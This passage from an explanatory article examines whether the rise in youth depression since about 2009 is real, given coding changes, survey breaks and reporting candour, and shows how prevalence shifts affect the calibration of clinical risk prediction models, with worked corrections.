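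The emergency series is harder to extend. The nearest later count, described in OrthoAtlanta's *Suicide-Related ER Visits In Children Rise*, covers nearly 5.4 million mental health visits by children aged 5 to 17 and shows a 24 percent increase from 2016 to 2022. It is poor evidence about self-harm because it combines self-injury with depression and other diagnoses, and because it starts in the year US hospitals changed how they record suicidal thoughts.

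The match between suicide and depression is also imperfect. Suicide rates began to rise in 2007, about three years before survey rates of depression. Depression rose most among girls, but the recent fall in suicide came mainly from young men, whose rate dropped by nearly 15 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with about 2 percent for young women. Suicide rates also vary widely by state. Corredor-Waldron and Currie report teenage rates of 5 to 6.6 per 100,000 in the five lowest states and 22 to 40.4 in the five highest, and they suggest that gun laws may partly explain why New Jersey avoided the national rise.

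Suicide trends in two groups fit the depression figures better. The suicide rate of girls aged 10 to 14 more than quadrupled between 2007 and 2024, according to a study reported in Williams (2026), *Girls’ suicide rate among ages 10 to 14 soars, study finds*. Few girls this age die by suicide, but they are entering the ages at which depression rose steeply. Among Black young people, depression seems to have risen later than among White young people. The Jed Foundation's *New CDC Data Show Youth Suicide Rates Are Declining* reports that suicide has become more common among Black teenagers, and that the rate for Black people aged 20 to 24 has now passed that of their White peers for the first time.

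Some of the recorded rise in suicide may come from coroners classifying deaths more accurately, as Twenge and colleagues concede. Suicide deaths are good evidence that something got worse for young people, but they are a poor measure of how much depression increased.

Reported rates of less severe and more severe problems have also moved in opposite directions. According to CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026), which covers the YRBS up to 2025, more high school students reported persistent sadness or hopelessness in 2025 than in 2015, but fewer reported being injured in a suicide attempt. Greater candour, a lower threshold for calling oneself sad, or better care for students in crisis would produce this pattern. Whatever the cause, raising predictions of injurious suicide attempts in line with the rise in sadness would have made them less accurate.

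### How much candour could explain

Twenge and colleagues argue against greater candour as the explanation, because if each generation were more open than the last, reported distress should rise steadily from older cohorts to younger ones. They found that serious psychological distress was most common among people born in the 1950s and the 1990s, and that it declined across the cohorts born in the 1970s. Among people born since 1980, it was lowest in the 1985 cohort, at 5.5 percent, and highest in the 1999 cohort, at 8.2 percent.

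This is evidence against a steady growth in openness, but not against a sudden one. Awareness campaigns and social media could have made people born in the 1990s much more open while hardly affecting people born in the 1970s, which would produce the same curve. Twenge and colleagues say they cannot entirely rule out greater disclosure.

A rough calculation suggests that greater candour explains only part of the rise. Corredor-Waldron and Currie cite a comparison of survey answers with medical records in which respondents failed to report a mental health diagnosis 36 percent of the time. If American adolescents had hidden depression at that rate in 2009 and not at all in 2019, the reported rate would have risen from 8.1 to 12.7 percent with no change in illness. It reached 15.9 percent, so about two fifths of the rise would remain. Assuming that nobody hid depression by 2019 favours the candour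 explanation, although hiding a diagnosis isn't quite the same as hiding symptoms.

The fall since 2021 is even harder to explain by changes in openness, because young people would have to have become less open within a few years. *Suicidal Thinking Is Falling Among Teens And Youth, New Federal Report Shows* (MindSite News, 2025) reports that the share of teenagers and young adults who seriously considered suicide fell from 12.9 percent in 2021 to 10.1 percent in 2024. A simpler explanation is that distress grew during the pandemic and eased afterwards. Greater openness may still account for part of the remaining difference between today's rates and those of 2009.

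### Screening and coding in medical records

Changes in medical practice affect hospital records much more directly than they affect surveys. Corredor-Waldron and Currie examined every hospital admission and emergency visit by New Jersey patients aged 10 to 18 from 2008 to 2019, except those for pregnancy and childbirth. They checked whether breaks in the trend coincided with changes in the rules.

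Visits with a suicide-related code rose from 50.3 per 10,000 adolescents in 2014–15 to 75.6 in 2018–19. Suicidal thoughts accounted for 24.9 of the additional 25.3 visits per 10,000. Visits for self-injury and suicide attempts barely changed, and teenage suicides in the state showed no clear trend.

In August 2011, federal guidelines recommended yearly depression screening for girls and women from the age of 12, and insurers soon had to pay for it. The recommendation didn't cover boys, so they could serve as a comparison group. From 2008 to 2011, 2 percent of boys' hospital visits and 3.5 percent of girls' included a mood disorder diagnosis. By 2013 the girls' figure was 4.7 percent, and the gap between the sexes had nearly doubled. Corredor-Waldron and Currie attribute this to screening. But national surveys show depression rising much more among girls than boys from about the same time,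 so a real difference between the sexes could also have widened the gap.

The change in coding gives a cleaner test. US hospitals adopted the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) in October 2015. For the first year, the instructions barred coders from listing suicidal ideation alongside a main diagnosis of a mental disorder. Revised instructions required them to list both from October 2016. Hospitals had a reason to comply, because insurers often pay more for cases with more secondary diagnoses.

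If the switch to ICD-10 caused the rise, ideation codes should have jumped in 2016. If the revised instruction caused it, they should have jumped in 2017. The regression found no significant rise in 2016 and a large one in 2017. By 2018, secondary diagnoses of ideation were 57.5 percent above their earlier level among teenagers with a mood disorder and had doubled among those with other mental disorders. Self-harm and attempts did not rise significantly in these patients relative to other teenagers.

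Nationally, incidents of suicidal ideation or attempts among people aged 15 to 19 jumped at the same time, rising by 6.6 percent a year between 2014 and 2016 and then by 28.7 percent between 2016 and 2017. Corredor-Waldron warned in a release from NC State (2023) that the detailed data come from one state and don't cover the pandemic. The study shows convincingly that a coding rule can create a trend in hospital records, but such a rule can't explain a rise in a household survey, where no coder is involved.

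In hospital records from before October 2016, a code for suicidal thoughts probably marked a more worrying case than it did afterwards, when the code became routine for patients with depression. If so, a model coefficient learned from the earlier records would overstate the risk of many newly coded patients.

*Secular trends in primary care utilisation for mental health problems* (2026) separates symptoms from illness in another way. It uses administrative records of visits to general practitioners by everyone in Norway aged 10 to 46, or 3,728,002 people. Norwegian doctors code the reason for each contact as either a symptom, such as feeling depressed, or a disorder.

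| Share of people aged 10–46 with a GP consultation for | 2010 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any mental health problem | 9.9 | 16.0 |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.73 | 1.8 |
| Depressive disorder | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Anxiety symptoms | 0.44 | 1.7 |
| Anxiety disorder | 0.95 | 1.4 |

According to BMJ Group's *Rather than increase in worsening psychological ill health, Norwegian study suggests*, depressive disorder codes did not increase comparably to symptom codes in either sex at any age. Yet in Norwegian surveys, the share of girls aged 14 to 17 with depressive symptoms doubled between 1996 and 2021. A model that predicts questionnaire answers in Norway would therefore have needed a large correction for prevalence, while a model that predicts depressive disorder codes would have needed almost none.

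The researchers suggest that people now seek help sooner, doctors have changed how they code, or both. But a change in coding could hide a real increase. If doctors now write "feeling depressed" for patients they would once have coded as having a disorder, the disorder count can stay flat while illness grows. The researchers could not test this because the records don't include severity. In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain, José César Perales, a psychologist at the University of Granada, accepted that help-seeking and coding are a plausible explanation but said the data don't rule out others. Another expert, quoted by the British Science Media Centre, pointed to a similar pattern that Archer and colleagues described in 2022 in UK records of anxiety.

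### Whether the questions still mean the same thing

Foulkes and Andrews (2022), in *The prevalence inflation hypothesis*, propose that mental health awareness campaigns contribute to rising rates both by helping people recognise and report symptoms they would previously have missed and by leading some people to interpret ordinary distress as a mental health problem. According to Mad in America's *Mental Health Awareness Campaigns May Actually Lead to Increases in Mental Distress*, Foulkes and Andrews argue that this interpretation can change how people see themselves and behave, which can make the distress worse.

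Only part of the hypothesis supports the claim that the rise isn't real. If a label makes someone withdraw from friends and feel worse, their symptoms have increased, and a model of symptoms should count that increase. The relation between risk factors and depression might also change, because people who become depressed through labelling may not have the usual risk factors.

There is little direct evidence on whether mental health awareness efforts contribute to the rise. Techno Sapiens' *Is "mental health awareness" counterproductive?* notes that this is still a hypothesis and that awareness efforts reduce shame and help people find care. Research.fi's *Can Awareness Backfire* describes a funded Finnish project to test an expanded version of the hypothesis in adolescents. Until results from such tests are available, nobody can say what share of the rise is due to awareness, and a correction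 that assumes a particular share would be guesswork.

Other critics focus on the difference between questionnaires and clinical interviews. van Dam, van Os and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm bells or echoes of hope*, cite a review by Richter and colleagues (2019), which found a slight increase in adult mental illness. The increase was significant in studies that used self-report questionnaires but not in those that used clinical interviews. They also cite a worldwide estimate that mental disorders among children and adolescents were stable from 1990 to 2019 and rose sharply during the pandemic. Neither finding settles the question for young Americans, since one concerns adults and the other is a world average that could hide a rise in some countries. van Dam and colleagues also report contrary evidence from NEMESIS, a Dutch survey of mental disorders. Between 2007–2009 and 2019–2022, the share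 of people with any disorder in the past year rose more among students aged 18 to 34 than among adults aged 35 and over.

Their more technical objection is that researchers often compare cohorts without checking that a questionnaire works the same way in both. The property to check is measurement invariance. For each question j, researchers fit an equation of this kind:

answer to question j = aⱼ + bⱼ × severity + noise

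Here severity is a person's underlying level of depression, aⱼ is how high people score on the question at a given severity, and bⱼ is how strongly severity affects the answer. The questionnaire is invariant if every aⱼ and bⱼ is the same in both cohorts. According to van Dam and colleagues, nobody had established invariance for a parent-rated scale used to compare children's emotional problems in two British cohorts.

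A small change in how people answer survey questions can greatly change the measured rate of depression. Suppose severity follows a bell curve and people count as depressed if they are more than 1.40 standard deviations above the average, as about 8 percent are. If the next cohort has the same severity but its threshold for answering yes falls to 1.12 standard deviations, 13 percent count as depressed. That change alone would produce the whole rise among Americans aged 18 to 25 between 2009 and 2017.

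Invariance tests can detect a change that affects some questions more than others. For example, if teenagers become more willing to say that they feel worthless but no more willing to report poor sleep, the pattern of answers will change. The tests can't detect people becoming more open about everything in proportion to how strongly each question reflects severity. In that case, each aⱼ rises by bⱼ × d, for some number d, and the equation becomes aⱼ + bⱼ × (severity + d). This is identical to an increase of d in everyone's severity, so a questionnaire can pass the test even if the rise comes from greater openness.

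The same limit applies to studies that repeat a questionnaire with a new generation. *Generational Shifts in Adolescent Mental Health* (2024) surveyed 1,211 adolescents and, 20 years later, another 1,081, following each group through grades 9 to 12. The recent group reported more mental health problems, and these increased over time. Surveying the same students repeatedly gives better evidence about how problems develop, but the answers are still self-reports.

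Researchers need to compare survey answers with an outside reference, as SAMHSA did when it updated its estimates of adult mental illness. In 2023 and 2024, trained clinicians interviewed a sample of adults who had taken part in NSDUH. SAMHSA used the interviews to fit a new model that estimates mental illness from survey answers, and applied it to every year from 2021 to 2025. The interviews check the answers against clinical judgment only for 2023 and 2024. They can't show whether the same answers meant the same thing in 2010, and they cover only adults.

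### Breaks in the surveys

NSDUH now combines web and in-person interviews, and people may answer questions about mood differently when no interviewer is present. This could account for part of the jump across the break between 2020 and 2021. SAMHSA released a revised 2021 data file with new weights in January 2024, and anyone who fitted a model to the earlier version should refit it.

Survey changes can also affect a model's predictors. In June 2024, SAMHSA changed its questions about where people received mental health treatment, so the 2025 treatment figures aren't comparable with earlier ones. It also changed a question about inhalants, in two steps, from use "for kicks or to get high" to use "to get high", which altered the measured rate of illicit drug use among adolescents. A model that uses treatment or drug use as a predictor could give different risks for 2025 respondents even if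 nobody's behaviour had changed.

Ma and colleagues list several breaks in the YRBS series in quick succession. The 2021 survey took place in autumn instead of spring, so students in each grade were around half a year younger than usual. The 2023 survey returned to spring but switched from paper to tablets, revised parts of the questionnaire and added a supplementary sample of American Indian and Alaska Native students. The response rate was about 60 percent in 2015, 2017 and 2019, 57.5 percent in 2021 and 35.4 percent in 2023.

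Non-response error is the share of people who didn't respond multiplied by the difference between respondents and non-respondents. If non-respondents were 5 percentage points more likely to feel persistently sad, the survey would have understated sadness by 2.1 points in 2021 and 3.2 points in 2023. The reported share of sad students fell by only 2 points between those surveys, so the increase in non-response could account for about half of the fall. It could also have hidden a larger fall, because nobody knows whether non-respondents are more or less sad than respondents. CDC adjusts its weights for non-response, but only for differences it has measured. NSDUH also shows a decline over the same years, and the 2025 YRBS found less sadness and fewer suicide attempts than the 2023 survey, which strengthens the case that the decline is real.

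In later surveys, students were also much more likely to answer the question about suicide attempts. In 2015, 3,057 of 15,624 sampled students (20 percent) gave no usable answer, compared with 767 of 20,103 (4 percent) in 2023. If students without an answer had attempted suicide twice as often as the others, and 10 percent of those who answered in 2015 reported an attempt, the true rate would be about 12 percent. If the true rate and that ratio were the same in 2023, the reported rate would be about 11.5 percent, and the rise from 10 percent would come entirely from more students answering.

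It is worth checking the response rate the survey achieved before using the 2025 data. In its *Sampling and Weighting Plan for the National YRBS*, CDC assumed a 55 percent response rate and changed the number of classes sampled from some schools. CDC published an overview of the survey's methods on 13 October 2026, according to *CDC Releases 2025 Youth Risk Behavior Survey Supplement on Adolescent Health* (2026).

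### What the dispute over causes implies

Researchers disagree about why depression rose, and the answer affects whether rates will stay high. Twenge and colleagues favour shorter sleep and the use of smartphones and digital media, which spread as adolescent depression began to rise. They consider economic causes unlikely because depression rose while unemployment was falling. A study of nearly 12,000 American children gives the social media explanation some support. According to the medical trade publication AJMC, it found that increased social media use was associated with rising depressive symptoms in early adolescence. This does not show that social media explains the national rise, because the effect would also have to be large enough.

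The timing of changes in several countries fits this explanation poorly. Among Norwegian girls, depressive symptoms rose most between 2006 and 2012, and smartphones were uncommon for much of that period. In Finland, adolescents' mental health changed little between 2014 and 2018, when smartphones were already common, and began to worsen with the pandemic, according to the University of Turku's *New Study Links COVID-19 Era to Increased Psychopathology in Adolescents*. American rates have fallen since 2021, although teenagers still have smartphones.

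Poor sleep is hard to interpret because it is both a possible cause of depression and a symptom of it. The share of US high school students who sleep at least eight hours fell between 2015 and 2025, so it remains a possible cause. School pressure is another, since students under more academic pressure tend to report more depressive symptoms, but it could explain the rise only if it increased at the right time and in several countries.

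If phones or sleep are the main cause, rates will probably stay well above those of 2009. If the pandemic caused much of the peak, they may fall further. The evidence doesn't favour one explanation strongly enough to justify building a forecast into a model. Using the latest measured rate and remeasuring it every year or two is safer.

Fitting a model to data on one cohort cannot settle the matter either. Suppose that growing up with smartphones adds 0.55 to the log odds of depression for everyone in a cohort. In the invented model from the first section, the constant would rise from −3.15 to −2.6. A model fitted only to that cohort would estimate the −2.6 but could not separate the starting level from the effect of smartphones. The smartphone variable would equal 1 for everyone, just like the column for the constant, so any two values that add up to −2.6 would fit equally well.

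Comparing heavy and light phone users within a cohort can show how a person's own use relates to depression, but not the effect of living among people who are always on their phones, because light users live among them too. If friends stop meeting in person, for example, a teenager without a phone also loses company. To estimate a shared effect, researchers need to compare cohorts or countries that differ in exposure and account for the other differences between them.

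### Choosing a reading

| What the data show | Likeliest reading | What to do with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reported symptoms rise, and self-harm or suicide rises in the same age and sex group | More illness, possibly with more reporting | Correct symptom predictions and event predictions separately, each to its own current rate |
| Reported symptoms rise, but injuries from suicide attempts fall | More candour, milder distress or better care | Correct a symptom model. Don't raise an event model, and check whether its self-reported predictors now make it overestimate |
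| Symptom codes rise in medical records and disorder codes stay flat | People seek help sooner, or doctors code differently | Leave a model of disorder codes alone. Correct a model of all consultations |
| A code jumps just after a change in the coding rules, and related injuries stay flat | The rule caused the jump | Don't mix records from before and after the change. Refit the model or drop the code |
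| Rates change across a known break in a survey | The size of any real change is unknown | Don't calculate a correction across the break. Use recent years from one side |
| Answers to some questions change much more than others | The questionnaire works differently in the new cohort | Check a sample of answers against clinical interviews before correcting anything |
| Several sources rise and then fall together | A real change that is partly temporary | Use the latest rate instead of the peak, and plan to check it again |

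## What a change in prevalence does to a model's predictions

Depression among Americans aged 18 to 25 rose from 8.1 percent in 2009 to 13.2 percent in 2017, according to CBS News' *Depression, anxiety, suicide increase in teens and young adults, study finds*. Depending on what else changed along with the rate, a model trained on 2009 data could now understate everyone's risk, understate it for some people and overstate it for others, or still be right for everyone.

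### Three changes that produce the same rise

Let Y stand for the outcome (1 for an episode, 0 for none) and X for the predictors. P(Y) is the prevalence, and P(X) is how common each combination of predictor values is. P(X given Y) is how common each combination is among cases and among non-cases. P(Y given X) is the risk for people with particular predictor values, which is what a prediction model estimates.

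In a prevalence shift, P(Y) changes and P(X given Y) stays the same. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of an outbreak, in which more people have the disease but it causes the same symptoms as before. In a predictor shift, P(X) changes and P(Y given X) stays the same. In a relation shift, P(Y given X) changes, but P(X) may not. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) uses the usual machine-learning names for these, which are label shift, covariate shift and concept shift respectively. Its example of a relation shift is a new clinical guideline that leads doctors to label the same patient differently.

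A prevalence shift also changes P(Y given X), but it multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, which makes it easy to correct.

The table below uses invented numbers and a single yes-or-no risk factor. In the old cohort, 20.7 percent of people have the factor. Their risk of depression is 20 percent and everyone else's is 5 percent, so the prevalence is 8.1 percent.

| | Share with the factor (%) | Risk with it (%) | Risk without it (%) | Prevalence (%) |
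|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cohort | 20.7 | 20 | 5 | 8.1 |
| After a prevalence shift | 22.4 | 30.1 | 8.3 | 13.2 |
| After a predictor shift | 54.7 | 20 | 5 | 13.2 |
| After a relation shift | 20.7 | 20 | 11.4 | 13.2 |

In the old cohort, 51 percent of cases and 18 percent of non-cases have the factor. In the prevalence-shift row, those two percentages stay the same and only the number of cases changes.

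A model fitted to the old cohort predicts 20 and 5 percent in every row. Those predictions are too low for everyone after the prevalence shift, right for everyone after the predictor shift, and too low only for people without the factor after this relation shift. The prevalence is the same in all three rows, so a team can't use it to choose a correction. The share of people with the factor is more informative, and the team can measure it without waiting for outcomes.

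### Correcting for a prevalence shift

The correction comes from Bayes' rule, which in odds form is:

odds of an episode given x = likelihood ratio of x × odds of an episode in the population

The likelihood ratio is P(x given an episode) divided by P(x given no episode), or how much more common a person's answers are among cases than among non-cases. It depends only on P(X given Y), so a prevalence shift leaves it unchanged. Writing the rule once for the old population and once for the new one, and dividing, cancels the likelihood ratio:

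new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

For ages 18 to 25, the prevalence odds were 0.081/0.919 = 0.0881 in 2009 and 0.132/0.868 = 0.1521 in 2017, a ratio of 1.73. Adding the natural logarithm of this ratio, 0.545, to a logistic model's constant multiplies everyone's predicted odds by 1.73.

| Old risk (%) | Old odds | New odds | New risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.053 | 0.091 | 8.3 |
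| 10 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 16.1 |
| 20 | 0.250 | 0.431 | 30.1 |

Two shortcuts for updating the predictions give different answers. Adding the 5.1-point rise to every prediction would raise a prediction of 20 percent to only 25.1 percent. Multiplying every prediction by 13.2/8.1 would raise it to 32.6 percent, and would push any prediction above about 61 percent past 100 percent.

An old score of 9.3 percent now corresponds to a risk of 15 percent, so a clinic that acts on risks of 15 percent or more should act on old scores of 9.3 percent or more. If it keeps applying the 15 percent cutoff to uncorrected scores, it misses everyone who scores between 9.3 and 15 percent.

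The number of people in this gap depends on how well the model ranks people by risk. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) simulates a diagnostic test with normally distributed scores. The mean is 0 for people without the condition and 1 for people with it, and the standard deviation is 1 in both groups, so the AUROC is 0.76. With such a test and the 2017 prevalence, about 152 of every 1,000 young adults would fall in the gap, and 28 of them would have an episode. The clinic would find 56 of the 132 cases with the uncorrected scores and 84 with the corrected ones. It would also have to see about 123 more people who don't have an episode, a trade-off it accepted when it chose a 15 percent threshold.

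*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found the same problem in medical imaging. Decision rules that worked best on development data did not carry over to data with a different prevalence, and the error in the predicted probabilities grew with the gap in prevalence. Temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate neural networks, was not enough to correct that error. It divides all the log odds by one number, so a prediction of 50 percent stays at 50 percent, whereas the correction for young adults has to raise it to 63 percent.

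Correcting for prevalence doesn't fix errors the model already had. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error stays the same size in log odds when the prevalence changes, although it may grow or shrink as a probability. For example, if the old model gave someone 20 percent when the right figure was 17, the corrected model gives 30.1 percent when the right figure is 26.1, so the error grows from 3 percentage points to 4.

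The correction matters less for models that separate cases from non-cases very well, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out. It barely changes predictions near 0 or 100 percent, moving 0.1 percent to 0.17 percent and 99 percent to 99.4 percent. Depression models seldom give such extreme predictions. The invented four-predictor model from the first section gives risks between 4 and 39 percent, where the correction makes a substantial difference.

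Researchers still use this formula in new clinical models. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) predicts whether an infection will resist an antibiotic before the laboratory result arrives. Its developers convert each prediction back into a likelihood ratio and apply the local hospital's resistance rate. They tested this by training the model on three hospitals and applying it to a fourth, leaving out each hospital in turn. They also created larger gaps in prevalence by resampling patients, while keeping the scores of resistant and susceptible infections distributed as before. I would give the resampling test little weight, because the correction assumes that those distributions stay the same and resampling guarantees it. The comparison between hospitals is a fairer test, because real hospitals can differ in more than prevalence.

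### When the old model is still right

The correction makes predictions too high when it is applied to a predictor shift. In the predictor-shift row of the first table, the risk factor spread from 20.7 to 54.7 percent of people, and the risk that went with it didn't change. The old model already gives more people the 20 percent prediction, so its average rises to 13.2 percent without correction. If a team saw the higher prevalence and multiplied everyone's odds by 1.73, the two predictions would rise to 30.1 and 8.3 percent. Because this counts the rise twice, the average would be 20.2 percent, or about 20 expected cases per 100 people where 13 occur.

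Van Amsterdam proves the general result that a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated when only P(X) changes. The proof requires the model to be right for every combination of predictors, not just on average, and it covers only combinations that occurred in the training sample. For example, if the true risks in the old cohort had been 25 percent with the factor and 3.7 percent without it, while the model gave 20 and 5, the predicted and true overall rates would both have been 8.1 percent. After the factor spread, the model would predict an overall rate of 13.2 percent, but the true rate would be 15.3.

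Van Amsterdam also argues that the kind of shift to expect depends on whether the predictors are causes or effects of the outcome. Symptoms are effects of depression, so if depression becomes more common, the people who have it should show the same symptoms as before. A model that detects current depression from symptoms should therefore rank people as well as before but lose its calibration. Age and cholesterol, however, are causes of heart attacks. If a clinic starts to see older patients, the risk at each age stays the same, so a prognostic model should keep its calibration while its AUROC changes.

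The evidence for this is suggestive. Van Amsterdam reanalysed 1,170 later tests of 342 heart disease models and found that the relative change in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 11 of the models were diagnostic, and the data did not include calibration, so the reanalysis could not test the other half of the argument.

By this reasoning, a model like the one Rocha and colleagues built, which uses facts about 15-year-olds to predict depression at 18, should stay calibrated if depression is rising because the model's risk factors are becoming more common. Van Amsterdam notes that calibration can fail when something outside the model changes too. Several suspected causes of the rise, including smartphones and the pandemic, are not included in any model fitted to people who were 15 in 2008.

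Several changes can happen at once and have opposite effects. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Patients became older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, so the average predicted risk rose from 5.6 to 7.6 percent. Actual mortality fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent, probably in part because care improved. The AUROC showed no steady decline. A prevalence correction based on the fall in mortality would have lowered a 7.6 percent prediction to 5.3 percent, still nearly twice the observed rate.

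### One constant for women and men

The rates Twenge and colleagues report imply that the odds of a depressive episode rose by a factor of 1.85 for women and 1.31 for men between the 1982 and 1999 birth cohorts, a difference that a single new constant in the model can't reproduce.

Suppose a model includes sex and matches the 1982 cohort exactly, and its constant is then raised until the predicted total is right for the 1999 cohort. If half the people are women, this multiplies each person's predicted odds by about 1.63.

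| | 1982 cohort (%) | 1999 cohort (%) | Model with one new constant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 8.9 | 15.3 | 13.7 |
| Men | 5.5 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| Both | 7.2 | 11.2 | 11.2 |

The predicted total is exactly right, but the model predicts 16 too few cases per 1,000 women and 16 too many per 1,000 men. To be right for both, it would need a new constant and a higher coefficient for being female, 0.86 instead of 0.52.

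The same figures show that this was not a pure prevalence shift. Women made up about 62 percent of cases in the 1982 cohort and 68 percent in the 1999 cohort. In a pure prevalence shift, cases would have the same mix of characteristics in both cohorts, so women's share would have stayed at about 62 percent.

An accurate average can hide the same kind of error for any predictor. In the relation-shift row of the first table, the prevalence correction produces an average prediction of 12.8 percent, close to the true 13.2 percent. But it predicts 30.1 percent for people with the factor, whose true risk is 20 percent, and 8.3 percent for people without it, whose true risk is 11.4 percent. The ranking of the two groups is still correct, so the AUROC wouldn't reveal the problem either.

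### Yes-or-no screens

Many schools and clinics use a questionnaire with a cut-off, which gives a positive or negative result instead of a probability. The questionnaire's sensitivity is the share of cases that test positive, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that test negative. Its positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are real cases, depends on prevalence.

Here is a screen with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85 at the two prevalences for ages 18 to 25.

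| Per 1,000 people | Prevalence 8.1% | Prevalence 13.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 81 | 132 |
| Cases the screen finds | 65 | 106 |
| Cases the screen misses | 16 | 26 |
| False alarms | 138 | 130 |
| Positive predictive value | 32% | 45% |
| Share of negative results that are cases | 2.0% | 3.5% |

The screen would now be more useful to a counsellor who follows up positive results, since nearly half of the students who test positive have depression. But it also misses 10 more cases per 1,000 people, and these go unnoticed unless someone interviews students who tested negative. A school that set its cut-off in 2009 to keep missed cases below 20 per 1,000 would now have to lower it.

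Positive predictive values fall quickly as an outcome becomes rarer. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest to detect early cancer in images of the oesophagus, scored with 100 normal images for every abnormal one. Several of the 11 teams' systems ranked images well, but most had low positive predictive values. At that ratio, about 5 percent of the positive results from the screen in the table above would be correct.

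Suicide attempts are nearly as rare. SAMHSA's rates for adolescents were 3.6 percent in 2021 and 2.9 percent in 2025. At those rates, the same screen used for attempts would have had a positive predictive value of about 17 percent in 2021 and 14 percent in 2025.

These calculations hold sensitivity and specificity fixed, which is right only for a prevalence shift. In the predictor-shift example, a screen that flags everyone with the risk factor finds 51 percent of cases in the old cohort and 83 percent in the new one, while its specificity falls from 82 to 50 percent. The AUROC stays at about 0.66, so monitoring it would not reveal that the screen now flags more than half the population.

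Sensitivity and specificity also change when the mix of mild and severe cases changes, which researchers call the spectrum effect. Suppose severity follows a bell curve and everyone's severity rises by the same small amount. If the share of people above the diagnostic cut-off rises from 8 to 13 percent, the share of non-cases who are within half a standard deviation of it rises from 11 to 16 percent. These people have many symptoms, and a questionnaire is likely to flag them, so specificity falls.

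In an example from Van Calster and colleagues, 26 percent of patients with an ovarian tumour at specialist cancer centres had a malignant one, compared with 10 percent at other hospitals. Every model in the study also ranked patients better at the cancer centres, with AUROCs from 0.90 to 0.95, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere. Because both prevalence and ranking differed, correcting for prevalence alone would not have captured all of the difference between the two kinds of hospital.

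### Models updated at the peak

The formula also works when prevalence falls. SAMHSA's adolescent rate was 20.8 percent in 2021 and 15.1 percent in 2025, so the prevalence odds fell from 0.263 to 0.178, a ratio of 0.68 with a logarithm of −0.39. A team that calibrated its model to 2021 and uses it on 2025 adolescents should lower a prediction of 20 percent to 14.5 percent, and one of 10 percent to 7.0 percent.

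Without that change, a service with a 15 percent threshold would act on everyone who scores above 15, although only people who score above 20.7 now have a risk that high. Adolescents who score between 15 and 20.7 have risks of about 11 to 15 percent, and the service would give them appointments meant for people at higher risk.

The decline has been similar among young adults. SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026) gives a rate of 14.2 percent for ages 18 to 25, down from a peak of 20.1 percent in 2022. A prediction of 20 percent from a model calibrated to 2022 should therefore be lowered to 14.1 percent for 2025.

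A team updating a 2009 model needs outcomes from recent users to estimate the correction directly. Multiplying the factor for 2009 to 2017 by the factor for 2022 to 2025 would leave out the change from 2017 to 2022, and because of the break in the survey, no comparable figures exist to fill that gap.

### Which predictors absorb a rise

Whether an old model's predictions rise along with prevalence depends largely on its predictors. Predictors that are settled early in life don't change with prevalence. About half of young people are female whatever the depression rate is, and a change that began when a 20-year-old was 15 can't alter what happened to her in early childhood. Family history can change, but slowly, as more relatives develop depression or become willing to talk about it.

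A prevalence shift also can't exactly describe a risk factor that was fixed in childhood. In the prevalence-shift row of the first table, the share of people with the risk factor rises from 20.7 to 22.4 percent, because cases are more likely to have it and there are more cases. But if the factor is childhood maltreatment, later depression can't make it more common. If the share stays at 20.7 percent and the odds rise equally for everyone, the constant has to rise by 0.58 instead of 0.545 to reach a prevalence of 13.2 percent. This difference is small enough to ignore in most uses.

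When depression becomes more common, predictors that describe a teenager's present life can raise a model's predictions, though often by too little. In the invented model from the first section, 10 percent of people are socially isolated and the average prediction is 8.1 percent. If isolation doubled to 20 percent, the average would rise only to 8.8 percent. Isolation alone would raise it to 13.2 percent only if about 80 percent of young people were isolated.

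Current symptoms respond most, and it is possible to work out by how much. The average prediction of an unchanged model is

prevalence × average prediction among cases + (1 − prevalence) × average prediction among non-cases

In a prevalence shift, the average prediction among cases and the average among non-cases stay the same. Each additional percentage point of prevalence therefore raises the overall average prediction by one-hundredth of the difference between them. For a model that uses only the result of the screen described above, the averages are 26.0 percent among cases and 6.5 percent among non-cases, a difference of 19.5 points. Its overall average prediction rises by about a fifth as much as prevalence, so it goes from 8.1 to 9.1 percent when the true rate reaches 13.2 percent. The average rises less for models that rank people less well. In the example with a single risk factor,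 it rises by about 5 percent of the increase in prevalence.

In this case, the team should still multiply everyone's odds by the full 1.73 despite the partial absorption, because the formula already accounts for the larger number of people with symptoms.

A model that predicts depression from symptoms will capture the whole rise only if symptoms become more common and each level of symptoms carries the same risk as before. In the follow-up study by Keyes and colleagues, high symptoms at 18 lasted into the early twenties more often in the youngest cohort than in earlier ones, which suggests that the risk of persistent depression at a given symptom level had increased. If a model trained on the earlier cohorts had used symptoms at 18 to predict symptoms at 21, its average prediction would have risen as more 18-year-olds reported symptoms, but it would still have been too low.

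Symptom predictors can also raise a model's predictions too much, as in the earlier example of a suicide model whose predictions rise only because students have become more candid about sadness.

Two models of the same outcome, used on the same young people in the same years, can therefore need different corrections, so a team can't reuse a correction worked out for another model. If social isolation caused most of the rise, a model that included it might need almost no change, while a model built on sex, family history and childhood events would need its constant raised by more than half a unit of log odds.

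## Testing the model on young people today

To measure how inaccurate a particular model is, researchers have to test it on recent data from young people whose outcomes are known. Statisticians call this external validation because the model is tested on people whose data weren't used to build it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure.

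### Before opening the data

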